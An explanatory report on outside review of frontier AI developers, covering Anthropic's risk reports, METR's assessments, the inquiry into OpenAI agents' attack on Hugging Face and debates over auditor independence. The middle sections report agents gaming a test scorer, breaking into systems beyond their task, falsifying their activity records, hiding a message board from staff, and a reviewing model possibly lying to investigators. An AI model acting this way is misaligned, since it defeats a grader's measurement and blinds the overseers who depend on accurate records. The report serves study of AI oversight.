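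Anthropic gave stronger evidence in its August report. According to Mowshowitz, it had tested models on problems its staff had already solved. Its best model found the root cause of 62.8% of them, and Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders can't rerun a test built from internal problems, but they can see whether the score in the next report is closer to 85%.

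### What the August report disclosed

Anthropic published its second periodic risk report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. Its bioweapon filters for contractors' chats had been off from May 2025 to April 2026, so Anthropic replaced its February rating of "very low" for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons with "low". The February report had understated the risk because Anthropic didn't know the filters were off. Readers could not have discovered this from the report, and neither could a reviewer who saw only the unredacted text.

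Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In an April report, it had already described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic made several other embarrassing admissions. By Mowshowitz's account, it reported that it had often exposed models' written reasoning to the process that graded them, the same kind of problem METR had uncovered in the pilot. It also said it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and it described a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had worked without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic listed weaknesses in its monitoring of staff use, and a METR employee who tested the monitoring found several more, none as severe as those Anthropic knew about.

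The disclosure of Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released, is harder to classify. Anthropic told the public about a risk that only its staff could observe, but it also advertised that it was further ahead than its products suggested.

Mowshowitz welcomed this openness but complained that Anthropic sometimes conceded an objection and then left its conclusion unchanged. Anthropic argued that the risk was low partly because its monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving model. Yet it had not noticed three break-ins by Claude during its own tests until the breach at OpenAI prompted it to check old records. Mowshowitz agreed that the risk was at least "low" and was inclined to call it "medium".

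The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. Outside reviews took place anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. If the Trust had requested the review, the policy would have allowed Anthropic to insist only on protecting confidential information. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning Anthropic's method but affirming that the risk was low.

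By then Anthropic had begun to give a METR team much wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to know nearly as much as its own staff and to publish their conclusions. METR used extensive non-public data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic treats as an early warning.

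This disagreement matters because crossing that threshold is one of the two conditions that make a full review compulsory even if the Trust doesn't ask for one. If Anthropic had agreed with METR in August, any significant redaction would have required it to commission a full review. The rule therefore protects readers least when Anthropic misjudges how capable its models have become.

### METR's report on four developers

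In all of these reviews, METR responded to a document that Anthropic had written, so Anthropic chose the questions and the structure of the argument. In early 2026 METR also tried writing the risk assessment itself. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the danger that AI agents used inside a company might deliberately cause harm there. It covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

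Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's description of the arrangements. All four companies let METR test internal models and read those models' reasoning, and shared unpublished evidence about how the companies keep their agents under control. METR grouped its six main findings under means (the harm that agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work, far more than Anthropic's 16.

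METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which pieces of their unpublished evidence METR could include in the public report, but they had no editorial control over METR's conclusions.

A company could still have used this right to keep its most damaging evidence from being published. To address this, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. If a company had redacted a damaging fact that affected those conclusions, METR would have had to disclose that something important was missing, even if it couldn't describe it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but METR has much less reason than the companies to get it wrong.

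A joint report also makes it easier to see what is normal in the industry. When a single developer admits to gaps in its monitoring, outsiders can't tell whether it is careless or merely more honest than its competitors. An evaluator that has looked inside four companies can tell by comparing them. The public gets only part of that benefit, because the individual reports are private.

### Risk reports or safety cases

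Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that developers should publish risk reports rather than focus on safety cases. Developers write a safety case to show that a system is safe enough for some use, and a risk report to estimate how dangerous the system is, whatever the answer.

This difference matters most when a developer intends to go ahead with a system that isn't safe. Suppose its staff privately think a new model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, but its leaders want to release it anyway because they expect a competitor to release something worse. The staff can't honestly write a safety case for that model. They could slant the evidence, stretch the meaning of "safe enough", or publish nothing. In a risk report, they could disclose the 3% estimate and the reason for going ahead, which is the information governments and the public most need.

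Anthropic's experience supports this argument. Karnofsky described the pressure on staff to find models safe when any other finding would have forced a pause. In August, by contrast, Anthropic could raise two of its risk ratings without having to withdraw a product. METR thought the conclusion of Anthropic's February reasoning about automated research was correct but found the evidence inadequate, so the reasoning would have failed as a safety case. In a risk report, a developer can say that it thinks the risk is low but can't prove it.

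The best argument for safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. If a company must show that its system is safe before using it, uncertainty counts against going ahead. With a risk report, the company can admit that it doesn't know whether the system is safe, decide to go ahead anyway, and publish the report after making that decision. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 when the public learned about it from the August report.

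A safety case also makes gaps in the reasoning easier to find, because its author has to connect each piece of evidence to the conclusion. METR repeatedly asked Anthropic to make its reasoning clearer in this way. In the pilot, it asked which evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. In March, it asked for testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. In May, it pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained why a model that can't replace a researcher also couldn't dangerously speed up research.

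Developers can get much of this clarity without promising to prove that their models are safe. Anthropic already writes parts of its risk reports as numbered claims with supporting evidence, so METR could accept some claims and dispute others. A risk report with that structure can be as easy to criticise as a safety case, and it leaves the developer free to reach an alarming conclusion.

The structure can't replace the burden of proof, but a burden of proof only works if someone can reject the proof. In the nuclear industry, a regulator can refuse to accept an operator's safety case. When a developer's own executives judge its safety case, they can accept a weak one, and the public may find the word "safe" more reassuring than the evidence justifies. Until an outsider has the power to refuse, an honest estimate of the danger is more useful to readers than a proof that only the developer has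 to accept. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its most capable models are safe, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide whether those arguments are good enough.

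## An incident inquiry at OpenAI and the dismissals that followed

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly dealt with harm that might happen. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI's agents (copies of its models that carry out tasks on their own) did real harm during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI and three outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. Five weeks after the reports, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, including its main technical contact for the outside investigators.

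### What the public knew before August

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, a day after it traced the attack to its own agents. On 29 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page analysis, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI (2026) promised that METR and Redwood would publish the terms and scope of their inquiry along with their findings.

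Readers still had little idea how large the attack was. Two models had taken part, and OpenAI had been running a great many copies of each, but at the end of July the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* described it as the work of two agents.

In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that agents had been swapping notes on a secret message board since May. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff hadn't noticed for weeks.

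### What each report added

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's report gave no number. OpenAI confirmed the outsiders' figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), so it could presumably have published one itself.

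Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Many news reports said the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their test, but the team found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. About 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records, which matters to any inquiry that relies on them.

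OpenAI's report covered a longer period and more of what its employees did.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | Outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | From May until after the discovery in July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 in contact, about 700 in the attack |
| The agents' own reasoning | Almost none quoted | Up to 30 verbatim excerpts, with others paraphrased |
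| Warnings that staff missed | Several described | Out of scope |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Described | Out of scope |
| Plans to prevent a repeat | Described | Out of scope |

OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging detail about its staff. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. This admission is credible because it hurts the company, but no outsider has published a check of whether the list of missed signals is complete.

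Some information appears in neither report. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. The outside report gives only the gist of the instructions. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

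Another incident came to light nine days after the reports. Two people outside OpenAI had searched the open web and found more than 15,000 edits on a German wiki for programmers, which they traced to OpenAI agents that had used the site as a message board in May. The Next Web says OpenAI officials had known for weeks, so they probably knew when the company published its report. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to examine whether it was part of a wider pattern, but mentioned in a footnote that OpenAI researchers had described the models' general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards.

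### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI and the outside team agreed on terms on 29 July, and Wijk and colleagues published them in unusual detail:

- **Time.** The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days.
- **Dates.** OpenAI chose the period. It began when an agent first gained administrator access to an internal system and ended with the last significant attack on Hugging Face.
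- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and their test. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope.
- **Data.** OpenAI selected and supplied the records. The team could ask for more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too.
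- **Redaction.** The team could always describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public.
- **Payment.** The team took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

The choice of data could easily have undermined the inquiry. OpenAI first supplied about 285 agent transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team tested how complete this set was by taking a random sample of messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to those transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and could trace about a quarter.

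OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The team estimated that these contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week. If the team had stopped after the two planned days, its report would have rested on a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence. A developer's first selection may be badly incomplete even when the developer is cooperating, and outside reviewers can use a random sample to reveal the gap.

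Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and the team couldn't read them all in six days. It therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The team caught Sol making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One of Sol's summaries failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that Sol lied to them.

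### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics argued that an inquiry on these terms wasn't independent, even if the investigators had integrity. OpenAI decided which dates they examined and what they could publish, and it could refuse to invite them next time. The narrow scope also protected the company's managers, because the outsiders weren't authorized to ask why staff let the tests continue.

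The investigators supplied some of the best evidence for this view. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this worry affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers can't see those changes. Like METR's report on four developers, the report opens with a statement about redactions, but that statement covers only information that OpenAI removed.

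OpenAI set the limits to protect its intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, responds that outside reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. Her comparison shows that close inspection is possible without giving up confidentiality, but not how much OpenAI could have shared within a few weeks, while it was still investigating.

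The investigators defended the arrangement as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in early, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that included the models' private reasoning, and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. It also twice gave them more time and data after they pointed out gaps. Their praise is somewhat less reliable because they hope to be invited again, but they describe their access in specific terms, and it went well beyond what readers of a system card get.

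The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control over the report for it to count as a fully independent inquiry. But a company determined to hide the scale of the attack would be very unlikely to have allowed the figure of 700 agents to be published, so readers can put considerable trust in what the report says about the agents. The report's lack of criticism of OpenAI's management is not evidence that management acted well, because the agreement excluded that subject.

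The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI supplied the data the outsiders used and drew on their findings in its own report.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with the outside team, and Balesni says he had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Both had campaigned to preserve developers' ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Wang was a prominent supporter of slowing down AI development.

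The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. On 1 September, a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Greenblatt, whom the investigators suspected of being the leaker, according to Balesni. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

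The researchers say the stated reasons were a pretext. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied in the post that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was dismissed for warning about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He had shared a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets.

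Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety advocacy played no part in the decision. It told NPR they had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI also said Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal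 chats* reports that OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

### What neither side has shown

OpenAI hasn't publicly said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or which rules they allegedly broke. It may have good reasons, since employees have a right to privacy and describing a leaked secret could spread it further. But those reasons wouldn't stop it from giving the three researchers a written explanation, which they say they never received.

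The researchers haven't shown that OpenAI acted on a hidden motive. Their evidence is mostly the timing of the dismissals and their own recollection of what managers told them. The timing fits both accounts, because the dismissals followed both a summer of outspoken advocacy and a damaging leak. The disappearing messages can't show which account is right, since they might have proved a leak or shown that the conversations were harmless.

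Each side would have made most of its public statements whether or not it was right. A company would deny punishing critics whether it had done so or had caught people leaking. Similarly, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have declared strong support for the researchers' safety recommendations even if it didn't support them.

A comparison with other employees would be more informative. The researchers' account would become much more likely if colleagues who never criticised the company had also used Signal to talk to outsiders and kept their jobs, and OpenAI's would if it had dismissed such colleagues for the same conduct. Neither side has published such a comparison.

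OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak gives the researchers some support. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. A second disputed case makes a pattern more plausible, but a company with valuable secrets is also likely to have more than one real leak.

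### Staff who speak to evaluators

The dismissals could weaken outside reviews even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Evaluators need employees to explain records, point out what is missing and contradict management when it is wrong. Consider a hypothetical researcher who earns $1 million a year and thinks that a frank conversation with an evaluator adds a 2% chance of being dismissed and losing a year's pay. The conversation has an expected cost of $20,000 to the researcher, while most of the benefit goes to other people. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe and may avoid them all.

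Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Wang fears that staff won't tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz noted that no current employees had commented, which would fit either fear or ordinary reluctance to discuss colleagues' dismissals. Evaluators could provide better evidence by reporting how many employees refuse interviews and whether the number has risen since October.

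In a letter to OpenAI's safety committee on 8 October, the three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Anthropic set such a rule that month when it widened METR's access, telling staff to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as model designs. A written rule helps cautious employees whether or not OpenAI treated the three fairly, but protecting employees from a manager looking for an excuse to fire them would require legal protection for whistleblowers.

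The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside oversight. On 22 October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. OpenAI evidently hadn't cut ties with either group, but the announcement doesn't show how freely OpenAI employees now talk to them.

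### How far one case can be generalised

This one case shows that a developer can give outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts without publishing its trade secrets, and that outsiders can find an important fact that the developer's own report leaves out. Other developers will now find it harder to claim that such access is impractical.

The case can't show how often developers are this open. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret and had much to gain from a credible investigation. An incident confined to a developer's own computers has no outside victim to report it. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This claim is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face and for the German wiki, where the agents left traces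 that outsiders could find, but it is nearly true of incidents that leave no such traces.

The dismissals are even weaker evidence about the industry. OpenAI fired three people on the same day after one investigation, so the dismissals count as one case. Nobody has published how often any developer dismisses employees who work with evaluators, or comparable employees who don't.

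## Who chooses, pays and edits the outside evaluators

OpenAI invited the investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack, set the dates they could study and removed text from their report. Developers have similar control over most outside evaluations of their models. It is hard to measure how much this control distorts the findings, because the public rarely has a second, independent result to compare with the evaluator's. Researchers had such a second result in an experiment on factory pollution in India.

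### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant in the experiment chose and paid a private firm to do this. The firm's staff visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to both the plant and the state regulator. No firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it costs to take all the readings at most plants, so auditors were presumably inventing some of the readings.

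Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part for two years. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for the new system, which made four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
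- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate its readings were, judged by the agency's.

The agency also took readings at some of the plants that had stayed in the old system, where auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones. Under the new system, false passes were 23 percentage points (80%) less common. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one.

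The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat readings mattered most. They have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

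The comparison within firms is the most useful result for AI because it shows that the same auditors were more honest when the client couldn't dismiss them. Hiring an evaluator with a good reputation may therefore not be enough if the evaluator needs the client's goodwill. Certification, rotation and the threat of punishment hadn't solved the problem either. The 29% figure doesn't apply to AI, because Gujarat's auditors were selling cheap reports that the regulator barely read, whereas AI evaluators usually publish under their own names and would suffer if someone exposed a false result.

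The repeat readings are the hardest part to copy for AI, because nobody can measure a claim like "the risk of catastrophe is very low" a second time, as a technician can by taking another sample from the same waste pipe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. An AI evaluator could therefore be completely independent and honest and still report a result that means little. A second evaluator could still rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, which would catch false reporting but not tests that measured the wrong thing.

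Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many competing audit firms. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and few evaluators have the skill to assess them, so assigning evaluators at random would be less practical. And Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an honest audit because the regulator could close them.

### Payment in money and in access

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does accept free access to the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

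Critics including David Sacks, the former White House adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The ties do exist, for example through Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had earlier helped METR develop the idea of such policies. But METR's findings don't seem to favour Anthropic. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its conclusion that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's research.

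METR avoids one kind of pressure by refusing fees, but it can't do this work unless developers keep inviting it in. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that worry about losing access had influenced some of their judgment calls. METR has the equivalent of Gujarat's central fund, but developers still choose their evaluator.

The developer also writes much of the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually grant access to private information through one-off agreements that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. A contract described in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology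 industry, but they matter more here because the confidential information may be evidence that a model is dangerous.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI pledged

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because bank supervisors answer to a government and the bank doesn't choose them.

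Amodei also said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". It proposed that developers and evaluators agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Evaluators would control their findings, and developers could protect sensitive information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said evaluators would get access similar to what Anthropic had offered.

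On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies were worried that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators from being embedded at two developers at once. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but a company's researchers are less likely to criticise it to an evaluator when a colleague is in the room, and an evaluator confined to one company can't tell whether its failings are unusual.

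Anthropic's terms became clearer on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that the company was developing:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | – |
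| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

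Amodei's promise about editorial control therefore largely holds for METR but not at the first level. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from SecureBio would deserve less weight than one from METR, even if SecureBio's experts are just as good, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it needs this power while new evaluators learn how its models work, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. That is a reasonable way to build trust between the two organisations, but it doesn't protect outside readers in the meantime.

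### The evaluator that also sells Claude

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also said that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

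For now, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. It wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. A pool would help most if someone other than the developers decided who received the money. Suppose six developers each paid $50 million a year into a fund, and a separate body assigned the evaluators. An evaluator whose report angered one developer could lose access to that developer but would keep its income. If each developer instead paid its own evaluator, the same report could cost the evaluator its whole $50 million contract.

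Accenture also has a larger interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, it would damage a product its parent company helps to sell. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, says evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. He is right, and Accenture would lose credibility as an evaluator if it hid a serious problem, but it still has a conflict of interest.

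On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean. AFP quotes three minimum conditions: AI developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with them, and it shouldn't accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. METR appears to meet all three on paper, but if a developer stopped inviting it after a harsh report, METR's access would in effect depend on its findings.

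### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside check, and a board committee to oversee everything. For the outside check, the companies will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (accord quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

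Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe, because a company could pass with lax controls that worked as designed. The auditors report to the board committee, and the accord doesn't specify how they should conduct their reviews. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. It leaves both to regular meetings where the companies are supposed to establish standards and best practices. The companies know the technology best, but they would be writing the standards for their own audits.

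Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and at first had no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
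| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet its own deadline by signing a contract. The accord is still useful to outsiders, because a company that hasn't hired auditors by January will have broken a public promise.

Anthropic had done the most by early December. METR's staff were working inside the company, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law requiring both audits and embedded evaluators. OpenAI had completed its October pilot with METR and Redwood. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had promised an auditor under the accord, which commits them to giving much less access than Anthropic gives METR.

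### How much an audit can prove

"Independently audited" could mean anything from an afternoon of testing a chatbot to a year of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, the auditor accepts fewer claims without checking them and examines the whole organisation, including models that only employees use and how managers make decisions.

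They regard the first level as the best of existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. The most advanced developers should soon reach the second level, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company.

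A hypothetical developer might claim to filter out requests for help with biological weapons on all its products. An auditor at the lowest level might attack the public chatbot and read the settings the company provides. If those settings were genuine, a reader could conclude that the filter worked on that chatbot during the test. An auditor at the highest level would have independently accounted for every product and every running copy of the model, so a reader could conclude that no important unfiltered product existed, even if the company had tried to hide one.

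Anthropic's eleven-month lapse is a real case between those extremes. The company's filters were off for contractors' chats, so an audit of the public chatbot would probably have missed the problem. To find it, an auditor would have needed to look at the whole company instead of one product, which is part of the second level. The auditor wouldn't have needed to see through any deception, because Anthropic didn't know about the problem either.

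METR's embedded team has much of the access that the second level requires. But the level a particular report reaches also depends on how much the team checks for itself.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An audit from March is weak evidence about a model the developer retrained in April, so each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

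They propose a separate body to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up under a 2002 law to supervise the accountants of listed companies. Such a body could serve some of the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat. But companies still choose and pay their accountants, and Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. If AI developers moved to pooled funding and lost the power to choose their evaluators, they would be accepting a change that older industries have mostly avoided.

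The plan has 48 authors, some of them from METR, Apollo Research and other groups that already assess AI models. These groups would gain influence, and in some cases income, if developers had to commission audits. But their experience is the reason to take the plan seriously, and its conflict-of-interest rules would apply to them.

### What an audit card would add

Readers need to know an evaluator's interests to allow for them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation come with a standard account of who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work.

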